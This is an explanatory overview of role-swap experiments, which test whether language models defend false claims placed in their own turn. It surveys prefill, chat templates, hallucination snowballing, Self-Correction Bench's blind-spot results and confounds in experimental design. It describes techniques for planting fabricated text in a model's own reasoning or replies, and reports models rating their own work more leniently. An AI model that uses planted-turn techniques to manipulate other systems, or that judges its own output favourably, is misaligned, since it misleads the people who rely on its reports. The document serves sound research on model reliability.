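# Role-swap experiments: do language models defend a false claim because it carries the assistant label?

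## Message roles, prefilled text and errors that persist

A role-swap experiment tests whether a language model treats a false statement differently depending on who appears to have made it. The experimenter keeps the wording fixed and changes only the statement's place in the conversation. It can appear in the model's own earlier words, in the user's message or, in some designs, in another source such as a calculator's output. The experimenter then checks whether the model names the error and rejects it, reaches the right answer without comment, or carries on as though the statement were true.

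Researchers run these experiments because language models often fail to correct their own mistakes. This matters in practice now that companies use models as agents, which work through long tasks by reading back their own notes and results. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that in such systems one agent's intermediate reasoning becomes another's input with no person checking in between, so a wrong figure from an early step can carry through many later ones. If the model would have caught that figure in a user's message, it had the knowledge it needed, and the error survived because of where it appeared. Changing how the software presents earlier work might then be enough to expose it. Rearranging the labels won't help much if the model would have accepted the figure from anybody.

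### How a conversation becomes one text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To write an answer, it adds each new token to the sequence and predicts again. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, describes a chat as still just a sequence of tokens for the model to continue. The user sees separate messages, but according to Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, the software joins them all into a single prompt before each reply, and the model has no other memory of the conversation.

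Special tokens, which the software reserves for this purpose, mark where each message in the joined text starts and where it comes from. The marker for a message's source is its role label, and the fixed format that turns a list of labelled messages into one text is the chat template. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes four common labels. System messages hold instructions and constraints, user messages hold input from outside, assistant messages hold the model's earlier output, including its reasoning and chosen actions, and tool messages hold the results of tool calls.

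Suppose a user asks whether 9677 is a prime number, and the company running the service has told the model to keep its answers short. With a description in place of each special token, the model receives something like this:

> (system message begins) Answer briefly. (message ends) (user message begins) Is 9677 a prime number? (message ends) (assistant message begins)

The text ends with an assistant marker, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The model's answer is then added to the text, and the model receives it as input with the next question. Apart from its wording, only its position after an assistant marker distinguishes that answer from the rest of the conversation.

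"The assistant label" differs slightly between model families because their templates differ. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Zephyr's template has a marker for each speaker, while Mistral's puts brackets around the user's messages and leaves the assistant's words outside them. Google's Gemma 3 has no label for tools, so Chen and colleagues could not run one of their experimental conditions on it.

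There is reason to suspect that the labels themselves affect a model's behaviour. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of general text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) note that post-training typically teaches the model to produce only the assistant's outputs, although it also reads the user's messages. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* that this uneven treatment could teach a model to use information differently according to its label, regardless of content. Role-swap experiments can test whether this happens with false claims.

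### Putting words in the model's mouth

The model's only input is the text, so anyone who controls the text can write part of the assistant's side. Prefill is text that someone else puts in the assistant's turn as if the model had produced it. The simplest way to do this is to leave the assistant's message unfinished. In the example above, an experimenter could add "No, 9677 is not prime, because" after the last marker and let the model continue. Programmers also use prefill for ordinary purposes, as in Hugging Face's example, where they supply the opening characters of a data record so that the model completes the record instead of chatting.

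In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) put prefilled text in three other places. They insert a passage into the reasoning before an answer, write roughly the first 25 words of the answer and stop mid-sentence, or invent an entire earlier reply. In one example, a model consistently prefers indie games to blockbusters, but the invented history shows it choosing blockbusters. The user then asks for one final answer.

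Role swaps and prefilled text work because, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put it in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, the context is the model's record of what it wrote. Text under the assistant label counts as the model's whether or not the model generated it. An ordinary chat model's computation depends on the tokens in the context, so if an experimenter pasted in the exact words the model would have written, the model would process them exactly as if it had written them.

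In practice the words are rarely the same, and researchers have borrowed two terms from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. On-policy text is generated by the tested model itself, while off-policy text comes from another source, such as a person, a different model, or a script that changes one digit in a correct solution. Off-policy text tends to contain choices that the tested model would have been unlikely to make, and models can sometimes detect the mismatch.

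Off-policy and on-policy text are each useful, but their results aren't simply interchangeable. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) relies mainly on off-policy errors because a model that fails to correct a mistake it made unprompted may simply not know better. That explanation is implausible for a model that lets "1 + 1 = 3" pass. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to on-policy text because a coding agent that reviews its own work is judging what it has just written, and testing it on somebody else's code may give the wrong idea of how it will behave.

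Experiments with prefill also differ in their turn boundaries, the points where one message ends and the next begins. If the experimenter leaves the assistant's message unfinished, the planted error and the model's continuation belong to the same message. If the experimenter invents a whole earlier reply and adds a new question from the user, the model responds in a new message. The boundary might affect whether the model corrects the error, regardless of labels. A sentence that breaks off after "because" is normally completed with a reason, and people who write explanations seldom stop halfway to contradict themselves, whereas disagreement is ordinary at the start of a new message. In Tsui's basic comparison, the label and the boundary change together, because the model continues the same message when the error is in its own turn and opens a new one when the error is in the user's.

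### Standard chat models and reasoning models

A standard chat model starts its answer right after the assistant marker. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning first, often with checks and reversals. The template usually keeps this reasoning in a separate block at the start of the assistant's turn.

An experimenter who wants to plant an error in a reasoning model's output therefore has to choose between the reasoning and the answer. Hugging Face explains that prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before the model begins, so the model can't reason in it, whereas prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open. Khullar and colleagues didn't test reasoning models on judging someone else's text within the same turn, because the companies' interfaces didn't allow it and the model's reasoning about the action wouldn't have matched its reasoning about the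 rating. Reasoning models also show a weaker asymmetry between speakers in several, but not all, of the experiments.

Restricted access limits which experiments researchers can run. Tsui worked largely with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because most closed models offered no fine control over prefill. The newest closed models are even more restrictive. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software company's changelog, records that Claude models from version 4.6 onward don't accept a conversation that ends on an unfinished assistant message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes another check, introduced to stop rivals from copying its models' reasoning. On the company's latest models, the interface returns an error if anything before an earlier block of reasoning has changed, unless the developer agrees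 to have that block removed. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists another breaking change, which is that developers can no longer turn reasoning off. The distinction between standard and reasoning models is therefore becoming less clear among the most advanced models, and much of the role-swap evidence comes from open-weight models or older closed ones.

### A wrong answer and its justification

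An earlier study related to these experiments did not swap roles. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. Each question in the third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether they connected two of the cities, which they never did. A model that answered wrongly would have to support its answer with something a reader could check, such as a factor, a name or a flight.

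ChatGPT answered wrongly 60 percent of the time and GPT-4 83 percent. Both nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered that it was not and that 13 × 745 equals 9677 (the product is 9685). Zhang and colleagues then asked about the supporting claim alone in a new session, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9677. On average across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its false claims and ChatGPT 67 percent. Zhang and colleagues called the pattern hallucination snowballing: the model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes that it would otherwise have avoided.

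Zhang and colleagues argue that testing whether a large number is prime takes more sequential steps than a model can carry out while producing a single token, so an immediate "No" is partly a guess. The guess stays in the text, and the model has been trained to write continuations that fit what comes before. After "No", the continuation that fits is a factorisation, whether or not one exists. They also point out that the model is trained to continue correct text, but in use it has to continue its own earlier output, including any errors.

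If that account is right, a model should make fewer errors when it reasons before committing to an answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question did lower the average error rate, to 9 percent for ChatGPT and 4 percent for GPT-4. But of the 58 questions that GPT-4 still got wrong, 55 involved a false claim that it could reject when asked separately. Making the choice of words more random changed little.

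The study showed what can be called consistency pressure, a model's tendency to keep agreeing with a claim already in its context even when it could tell that the claim is false. Each case needs evidence that the model could tell. ChatGPT recognised 97 percent of the errors in its flight routes but only 37 percent of its false factorisations, so in the prime-number questions, much of what looks like commitment may be ignorance.

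The two models are long out of date, and the study is now of historical interest. It also didn't test whether a model defends a false claim because the claim carries the assistant label. When Zhang and colleagues checked a claim in a new session, they removed the original question and the "No" the model had committed to, turned the claim into a question, and moved it from the assistant's turn to the user's. Any of these changes could have led the model to answer correctly. Their own explanation doesn't depend on who made the claim. They argue that a model's output tends to fit its context, which includes the user's prompt as well as the model's earlier output, and they compare snowballing with what happens when a user's question contains a false premise, such as which linguist invented the lightbulb.

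The result also did not show that models could correct their work on request. A year later, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the research and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets a model to correct itself on general tasks. They identified the bottleneck as the feedback step, where the model has to say what is wrong with its answer. A model might fail at that step because it can't detect the error, or because the error is in its own turn.

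Later work therefore asked whether errors persist because of who stated them or only because they are in the text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to the text. It argues that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the model's learned association with a false continuation, regardless of who supplied the premise. Tsui attributes snowballing to the speaker, as a case of the self-correction blind spot, in which a model reaches the right answer less often when an error is in the model's turn than when it is in the user's.

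Researchers interpret the role of the assistant label in three ways, which differ on whether the label itself matters or any confident earlier text would have as strong an effect. Tsui's interpretation is that the assistant role suppresses correction, so a model that can fix an error fails to do so when the error appears in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues represent the view that models protect answers they take to be their own, judging work more leniently when the conversation implies that they produced it. Pan and colleagues come closest to the third view, that any earlier text makes a model more likely to agree with it and that the user's text often has the strongest effect.

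## How a role-swap experiment is built and what can confound it

An experiment can tell these three views apart only if little changes besides the role label. An invented example helps show what else changes. A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10, so the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The false claim is "The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes", an easy slip when subtracting clock times. The model must then give the train's average speed over the 155 km journey. The clock times give 60 km/h, while the false duration gives about 64 km/h (155 km in 145 minutes), so the answer usually shows which of the two the model used.

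### Three versions of one conversation

In the assistant version, the claim is the model's apparent reply to an earlier question:

> (user message begins) A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. How long does the journey take? (message ends) (assistant message begins) The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes. (message ends) (user message begins) The route is 155 km long. What is the train's average speed? (message ends) (assistant message begins)

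In the user version, the user supplies the duration:

> (user message begins) A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes. The route is 155 km long. What is the train's average speed? (message ends) (assistant message begins)

In the third-party version, the user quotes somebody else:

> (user message begins) A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. A travel website states: "The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes." The route is 155 km long. What is the train's average speed? (message ends) (assistant message begins)

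The quoted claim still carries the user's label, and only the wording attributes it to a website. Giving the outside source its own label requires a tool message. Chen and colleagues used one, presenting the false claim as the output of a tool named "calculator".

Two baselines are also worth running. The first omits the claim to show how often the model gets 64 km/h unaided, since those answers would otherwise seem to come from the claim. The second replaces the claim with the true duration, to distinguish a model that is good at catching users' errors from one that objects to whatever users tell it. Chen and colleagues relabelled only false claims, and they say the natural next step is to measure how often models would "correct" a true one. Khullar and colleagues had models rate both code that passed its tests and code that failed them, which makes this comparison possible.

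### What a study can score

Studies of the same swap can reach different conclusions because they score different things.

| Outcome | What it looks like in the train example |
|---|---|
| Naming the error | The model writes that the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes, not 2 hours 25 |
| Silently working out the right answer | The model answers 60 km/h and never mentions the false duration |
| Building on the error | The model divides 155 km by 2 hours 25 minutes and answers 64 km/h |
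| Defending the error when challenged | The user asks whether the duration is right, and the model insists that it is |
| Rating the error | The model scores the claim's correctness from 0 to 10 |
| Choosing between rival claims | One speaker gives 2 hours 25 minutes, another gives 2 hours 35, and the model picks one |

Tsui counts correct final answers, so a model gets the same credit for naming the error as for silently avoiding it. Chen and colleagues' main score counts only naming the error, though they score final answers and adoption of the error separately. Khullar and colleagues mostly use ratings. Pan and colleagues have the user and the assistant contradict each other in conversations where nothing else favours either claim. To copy that design with the train example, an experimenter would have to delete the clock times, because the model could use them to calculate which claim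 is right.

A challenge from the user puts pressure on the model, which may give way to oblige the user instead of checking the sum. The experimenter should therefore challenge true claims too. Ratings can also be distorted by anchoring, because people and models may favour any answer that is already on the page. Khullar and colleagues checked for this with multiple-choice questions. The model rated every option, chose one, and then rated them all again. If an option's rating rises as much when the experimenter inserts it as when the model chooses it, the cause is anchoring. Only a larger rise for the model's own choice suggests that it is favouring itself.

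Researchers usually have another language model judge the thousands of responses. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, which was also one of the models they tested. A second judge agreed with it on 92.5 percent of 200 responses, but on only 82.5 percent of those Qwen had written. Tsui compared three judges on 238 responses, and all three agreed on 95 percent. Searching the text for a fixed phrase such as "Final answer" takes less computation but can be less accurate. Chen and colleagues found that it missed correct answers in unusual wording, and did so more often in some conditions than in others. Such uneven errors can make it look as if the label has an effect when it doesn't.

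### What changes along with the label

The most obvious confound is the turn boundary. If the experimenter leaves the assistant's message open after the false duration, as in Tsui's main comparison, the model continues that message, whereas in the user version it always starts a new one. This probably lowers correction in the assistant version and exaggerates the label's effect. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary role and turn position independently. Experimenters can control for this by having the model start a new message in every version. Khullar and colleagues do so in one of their formats, where the model's work appears in an earlier assistant message and the user then asks for a rating. However, their neutral format opens a fresh conversation, so the amount of preceding text still differs.

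Position and repetition are easy to overlook as confounds because a "relabelled" claim is sometimes copied rather than moved. Chen and colleagues leave the false claim in the model's earlier reasoning and add a copy under another label just before the final instruction. The claim therefore appears only once in the baseline, some way back, while the other conditions add a second, recent copy. This could make the error more noticeable and exaggerate the effect of the label. It could also understate the effect if the model treats the second copy as confirmation or gives recent text more weight. Chen and colleagues controlled for both position and repetition by placing a second copy at the same late point inside the model's own reasoning.

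Moving the claim instead of copying it avoids the repetition but leaves a gap in the conversation. In the train example, if the assistant's message no longer gives the duration, the user's question about the journey time goes unanswered, and the experimenter has to delete the question or invent a different reply.

The words around the claim can also raise or lower trust in it. "A travel website states" is more neutral than "A travel website claims", and a tool named "calculator" sounds like a reliable source for arithmetic, which would reduce correction. An experimenter can remove such differences by using the same surrounding words under every label, or none, and then repeat the experiment with other phrasings. When Chen and colleagues put "Wait" before the user's claim, models corrected it less often in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task, and more often in 2. Khullar and colleagues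 tried several framings for their neutral prompt, including a request to judge objectively, and the ratings changed little.

A harder problem is that moving a claim from one role to the other can change what the model is being asked to do. Tsui's simplest example asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3." In the assistant's message, this claim completes the exchange, so the model stops. But in the user's message, it seems to be an attempt that the user wants checked, so the model replies that it is wrong. Some of the gap may therefore reflect ordinary conversation, in which people respond to someone's claim but have no reason to reply to a finished answer. That would make the label's effect look larger than it is. If the user seems instead to be stating a premise ("take the journey as 2 hours 25 minutes"), accepting it is cooperative, which makes the label's effect look smaller.

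The train example reduces this problem by giving the model the same further task in every version. A stronger control is to add the same explicit instruction to check the earlier figures, but the experiment then measures whether the model corrects errors when told to look for them, not whether it does so unprompted. The wording of the instruction also matters. Chen and colleagues tried five wordings with Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic problems, comparing a claim in the model's own reasoning with one also placed in a system message marked as memory. With their standard wording, the model named the error in 16.7 percent of trials when the claim was only in its reasoning and 70 percent when it was also in the memory message. When the instruction told the model to point out any wrong value by name, the figures were 33.3 and 40 percent. The gap narrowed mostly because the memory condition fell by 30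 points, although Chen and colleagues suggest that the higher baseline left less room for improvement.

The planted text may also differ from what the model would write. A model that normally writes out its subtraction in steps might not treat a bare "The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes" as its own, and so might defend it less. The experiment would then understate any tendency to defend its own work. An unusual error may also be easier to spot under every label, which pushes all the scores towards the maximum and shrinks the gap between them. Experimenters can control for this by using errors that the tested model actually made.

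Real errors bring a selection problem, though. If the experimenter collects only mistakes that the model left uncorrected, the assistant version's accuracy is zero by construction, as Tsui points out. Generating a fresh continuation after each error partly solves this. Planted errors can have a milder form of the same problem. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model had failed to correct the planted claim in its own reasoning over two further turns. They then added the instruction to check, so the baseline could rise above zero, but choosing tasks on which one condition has failed tends to make that condition look worse. They acknowledge that their results describe these selected cases and not how common the problem is in use. Selecting tasks by whether the model can solve them with no false claim present would avoid favouring either condition.

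### Separating label, boundary and authorship

A factorial design varies several factors in every combination, so that the experimenter can measure the effect of each one separately. In the train example, the user might first give the clock times and the distance and ask for the average speed. The assistant's message then opens with "Let me see," and the claim can follow in any of four ways.

| Label on the claim | Where the model starts writing | Arrangement |
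|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Same message | The claim follows "Let me see", and the model continues from there |
| Assistant | New message | The claim follows "Let me see" and ends the message; the user writes "Please continue" |
| User | New message | "Let me see" ends the assistant's message; the user writes the claim, then "Please continue" |
| User | Same message | The user's message stays open after the claim, and the model continues it |

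The two arrangements in which the model starts a new message contain the same words in the same order, and differ only in whether the claim ends the assistant's message or begins the user's. The comparison between them therefore isolates the effect of the label as closely as a conversation allows. Comparing the two arrangements that put the claim in the assistant's message isolates the effect of the message boundary.

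Suppose, with invented figures, that the model names the error in 20 percent of trials when it continues its own message, 45 percent when the claim is in its own finished message, and 70 percent when the claim is in the user's message. With only the first and last conditions, a researcher would find a gap of 50 points and might attribute all of it to the label. In this example, the message boundary accounts for 25 points and the label for 25.

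An open-weight model can be made to continue an unfinished user message, but the results are hard to interpret. Post-training mostly teaches models to write the assistant's side, so a low correction rate might only mean that the model is imitating a user who doesn't correct things. Without this condition, though, the experiment can't show whether a message boundary has the same effect under the user and assistant labels.

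Authorship, meaning who really wrote the text, has to be tested differently. An ordinary chat model processes identical text the same way whoever wrote it, so authorship can make a difference only through wording. Testing it therefore requires a longer passage, such as a paragraph of working that contains the false duration.

Two passages by different writers will differ in quality as well as in style. A way round this is to have two models, A and B, each write a passage, and to test both models on both. Let G(reader, writer) be the correction rate when a passage is under the user's label, minus the rate when it is under the assistant's. The effect of authorship on the label gap is then

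½ [G(A, A) + G(B, B)] − ½ [G(A, B) + G(B, A)].

If A's passage is clearer, that clarity affects both readers and largely cancels out. A positive result means the label matters more when a model reads its own writing. Khullar and colleagues made this comparison by having models rate one another's code as well as their own. However, the result could not show that a model recognises itself, because a model's own style is also more predictable to it than anyone else's.

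With two writers and the three usable arrangements, each model faces six conditions, and each condition needs many problems. Chen and colleagues used 30 tasks per condition, so each task changes a rate by 3.3 percentage points. Thirty tasks are enough to detect a large gap but not to compare two gaps precisely. The conditions should also be run at the same time. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on the same model, with the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, the baseline rose from 16.7 to 30 percent and the memory condition from 70 to 80 percent. The gap between them barely changed, but comparing the old baseline with the new memory condition would have overstated it.

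The experimenter can also vary stated authorship separately. The words "a travel website states" can go in either the assistant's message or the user's. Khullar and colleagues likewise separate stating who wrote a piece of code from implying it through the code's position in the conversation.

### Why identical text can pose a different question

Chen and colleagues compute a digital fingerprint of the claim in every trial and discard any trial in which it doesn't match the original. This guarantees that the claim's text is identical under every label, but the question put to the model may still differ.

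Software splits text into tokens partly based on the surrounding characters, so the first word of a claim may become a different token after a message marker than after a space. For closed models, Chen and colleagues could check only the text they sent, because the companies don't reveal how it is split. Templates can also rearrange messages. Gemma 3's template has no system label and turns a system message into a user message. This made the memory condition and the plain user condition identical, and both scored 96.7 percent.

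The larger reason is that the meaning of a sentence depends on who says it and when. "The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes" is an answer from the assistant and a result from a calculator, but from the user it might be a premise, a guess or an attempt to correct the timetable. A model that treats these differently may be behaving sensibly, since users often have information about their own journeys that the model lacks. Words that point to a speaker make the problem worse, because the "I" in "I make it 2 hours 25 minutes" refers to a different person under each label. The same instruction can also apply to different things. "Check your reasoning" clearly covers a figure in the assistant's message, but it does not obviously cover one that the user supplied.

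A role swap can therefore show that a model responds differently to the same string under different labels. To call the difference a mistake, we must also assume that the right response is the same under every label. That assumption is safe in the train example, where the clock times in the conversation show that the claim is false, but much less safe when the only evidence for a claim is who made it.

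### What providers and templates allow

Researchers can't run all of these conditions on every model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for the company's newest models, states that prefilling the assistant's message returns an error. OpenAI's interface apparently doesn't offer prefilling either. An unofficial reply in the developer-forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* says that the interface always opens a new assistant message, and that the model may continue the supplied text or start again.

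Other providers still allow prefill. DeepSeek's reference guide, *Chat Completions API*, lists it as a beta feature for both the answer and the reasoning before it. Huawei Cloud, which hosts models for other companies, documents settings that continue an unfinished assistant message. Researchers can also run open-weight models themselves and write the input text however they like.

These restrictions mainly rule out the condition in which the model continues its own message. An experiment can still include a finished assistant message earlier in the conversation. OpenAI lists "assistant" among the roles an input message may have. For Claude, the evidence is an error message that a developer, cormierjohn, quotes in the forum post *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. The error message requires only that the conversation end with a user message.

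Errors that a Claude model really made are harder to use. On the newest models, Anthropic's check on earlier reasoning now applies to every account. If a claim has moved from the assistant's message to the user's, the request fails that check unless the researcher drops the reasoning that followed. The researcher would have to drop it in both versions, because otherwise the model would see its earlier reasoning in only one condition, which would add another confound.

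Software between the researcher and the model can change an experiment without warning. When a conversation for a newer Claude model ends with an assistant message, Agno's software adds a user message so that the request goes through. A researcher who meant to test how the model continues an assistant message would instead be testing how it replies in a new one, and would probably underestimate the effect.

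A missing tool label can also confound the results. Gemma 3's template drops tool messages, so in Chen and colleagues' tool condition the model never saw the extra copy of the claim, and its score exactly matched the baseline of 30 percent. Someone who saw only the score could have concluded that the tool label has no effect on Gemma. With an open-weight model, researchers can catch this problem by printing the full text the template produces.

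## The view that the assistant role suppresses correction

On this view, a model often has the knowledge to fix an error but is much less likely to use it when the error is in its own turn. The main evidence is *Self-Correction Bench*, which Tsui, an independent researcher, first posted in July 2025 and later revised. The name for this effect, "self-correction blind spot", comes from a finding in psychology that people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves.

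Tsui's case for studying self-correction starts from the chance that any token a model writes is wrong. If that chance is never below ε, the probability that a text of n tokens contains no error is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as the text gets longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a text of 1,000 tokens would be free of errors about 37 percent of the time. Many errors don't affect the final answer, and real errors aren't spread so evenly. Still, a model that writes long answers will make mistakes, and its reliability depends partly on whether it recovers from them.

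### The same error in two places

In one of the benchmark's problems, the task is to count the ways to seat five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent around a circular table with each party together. The planted solution is correct that the three parties can be arranged in two ways, but it uses 60 instead of 120 for the number of ways to order five people, which gives 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

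In the assistant condition, the user asks the question and the faulty solution appears in the assistant's message. Tsui leaves out the token that would end that message, so the model continues from the error. In the user condition, the user's message contains the question followed by the same solution, and the model writes a reply. Neither version asks the model to check anything, because that instruction would have made the prompts less alike.

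The benchmark has three datasets, which differ in difficulty and in how realistic the errors are:

- **SCLI5** ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is smaller. A script supplies the wrong answers.
- **GSM8K-SC** has 1,313 school word problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote each worked solution to include one mistake, which could be a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or a slip in carrying it out. A second model then followed the faulty reasoning to confirm that it led to the wrong answer, and Tsui dropped six problems that failed this check.
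- **PRM800K-SC** has 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that a version of GPT-4 really made. These errors are realistic, but they are still off-policy for the models that Tsui tested.

Tsui ran 14 open-weight models without reasoning, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Mistral families. Each model could use up to 1,024 tokens to continue or reply, with most of the randomness removed from its choice of words. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each final answer with the correct one, and Tsui checked 100 results from each dataset by hand.

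The judge's instructions differed slightly between the conditions. The judge had to decide whether the model had "finally" given the right answer when the error was in the assistant's turn, and whether the response "contains" it when the error was in the user's message. A reply that mentioned the right answer and then abandoned it might pass only under the second wording. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since the answers are mostly single numbers or letters, but identical instructions would have been safer.

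### Calculating the blind spot

Tsui defines the blind spot as a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 20 percent of trials when the error is in its own turn and in 80 percent when the error is in the user's. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75, or 75 percent. A blind spot of zero means the error's location made no difference, and a negative one means the model did better with the error in its own turn. If the model never reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's turn, the ratio is undefined, and Tsui sets the blind spot to zero.

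Dividing by accuracy in the user condition is meant to keep problems that are too hard for the model under either label from counting as evidence about the label. But when both accuracies are low, a small difference can produce a large score. With accuracies of 5 and 10 percent, the blind spot is 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.50, although the gap is only five percentage points and the model nearly always fails in both conditions.

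The real results on PRM800K-SC are similar. Llama-3.1-8B was right 2.0 percent of the time with the error in its own turn and 18.1 percent with the error in the user's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 47.5 and 77.5 percent. Llama's blind spot is therefore 89 percent and DeepSeek's 39 percent, even though DeepSeek's gap is 30 points and Llama's only 16. The gap in points measures how many more errors a model would fix under the other label.

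Across the 14 models, the average blind spot was 64.5 percent, meaning that when the error was in the assistant's turn, the models lost on average nearly two-thirds of the accuracy they had when it was in the user's message. This differs from the share of errors in the assistant's turn that they failed to correct, which was about 50 percent on SCLI5, 82 percent on GSM8K-SC and 80 percent on PRM800K-SC.

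### Results across models and tasks

The averages for each dataset show how much accuracy depended on where the error was. The last column applies Tsui's formula to the two averages beside it, so it only approximates a figure calculated model by model.

| Dataset | Accuracy, error in assistant's turn | Accuracy, error in user's turn | Blind spot from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 45% |
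| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 68% |

GSM8K-SC gives this view its best support. The models solved the problems nearly nine times in ten when a faulty solution appeared in the user's message, but less than one time in five when the same solution appeared in their own turn. Not knowing how to solve the problems can't explain a difference that large.

Tsui also raised the output limit to 4,096 tokens on PRM800K-SC, but this did not remove the gap either, and most scores hardly changed. The main exception was DeepSeek-V3. The shorter limit had understated its gap, since with the longer one its score rose from 77.5 to 93.8 percent when the error was in the user's message but only from 47.5 to 50.9 percent when the error was in its own.

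The pattern also appeared in two closed models whose interfaces allowed the experiment. The blind spot was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, both of which are now several generations old. These rates are below the open-weight average but still substantial. On tasks outside mathematics the blind spot was 62.8 percent, so the effect does not seem to be specific to mathematics.

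Correction rates varied widely between models, however. When a trivial error appeared in the model's own turn, Llama-4-Scout reached the right answer 97.6 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 92 percent. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, did so less than 1 percent of the time. The error carried the assistant label in every case, so the label can't suppress correction by itself. Its effect must depend on how developers trained the model.

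Tsui's results for reasoning models, whose blind spots were small and sometimes negative, support the same conclusion. Qwen3 allows a direct comparison because users can switch its reasoning on or off. When the error was in the assistant's turn, Qwen3-32B's average accuracy over the three datasets was 4.6 percent with reasoning off and 89.4 percent with it on. Qwen3-14B's rose from 12.1 to 84.3 percent. The view therefore applies best to models that answer without reasoning first. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, which gives standard models few examples of an assistant correcting itself.

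### What happens after "Wait"

Tsui noticed that the models' wording changed along with their accuracy. When the error was in the user's message rather than the assistant's turn, their responses to GSM8K-SC contained nearly three times as many correction markers, words such as "Wait", "But", "No" or "Hold on" at the start of a sentence. On PRM800K-SC they contained 74 percent more. This could be a by-product of correcting more often. To test whether such words can cause a correction, Tsui added "Wait" right after the planted error in the assistant's turn and let the model continue.

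The single word reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3 percent in relative terms, from 64.5 percent to roughly 7. Accuracy rose from 49.9 to 95.7 percent on SCLI5, from 18.3 to 79.6 percent on GSM8K-SC, and from 20.0 to 50.4 percent on PRM800K-SC. With the word added, the models did slightly better on the trivial questions than when the error was in the user's message.

"But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait", raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC to about 61 and 60 percent. Tsui suggests that "Wait" usually signals that a speaker is reconsidering, while the other two often just introduce a contrast.

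In the version presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Tsui concludes that the ability to correct errors "exists but requires activation". The GSM8K-SC result is strong evidence that the ability exists, because a model had to work out the right number to score and couldn't do that merely by contradicting what came before. The SCLI5 result is weaker evidence, because half of its questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model that rejects the planted answer to one of those has only the right answer left.

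"Wait" is also a strong hint to the model that something is wrong, because in ordinary writing the word nearly always comes before a change of mind. Someone who wanted to use it to improve a model's answers would still need to know how often it makes the model abandon a correct solution, which can't be measured on a benchmark where every solution contains an error.

The experiment narrows down what "suppresses" could mean. Accuracy came close to its level in the user condition, even though the error was still in the assistant's turn and the message was still unfinished. The models could evidently recognize an error under their own label and fix it. They seldom started a correction themselves, but they could usually complete one once its first word was supplied.

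### Errors that the models made themselves

Tsui also tested errors that the models had made unprompted, because planted errors don't show how many of its own real mistakes a model can recognise. When the models' own errors appeared as external text, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them.

These figures are not comparable with the 64.5 percent average. The test includes only errors that the model left uncorrected, so a single success in the user condition would give a blind spot of 100 percent. The informative number is the share of these errors that the model could catch in the user condition.

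Tsui treats that share as a lower bound on how many natural errors a model can fix. If the model catches an error in the user's message, it evidently had the ability to fix it. If it misses the error, it may lack that ability, perhaps because the misunderstanding that produced the mistake also prevents the model from detecting it. Or it may have the ability but need a clearer prompt, such as an instruction to check the working. The test counts both cases as failures, so the true share of fixable errors could be higher.

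Some of the successes may be luck, since a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes works where the first did not. Lucky successes inflate the apparent benefit of the new label. One could estimate this effect by giving the model the original question again with no error in the context.

Even with these uncertainties, the results support a more modest practical claim. Moving a planted error to the user's message raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC by 70 percentage points, but moving a natural error corrected at most about one case in nine. Most of the natural errors persisted under either label.

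### Role and turn boundary change together

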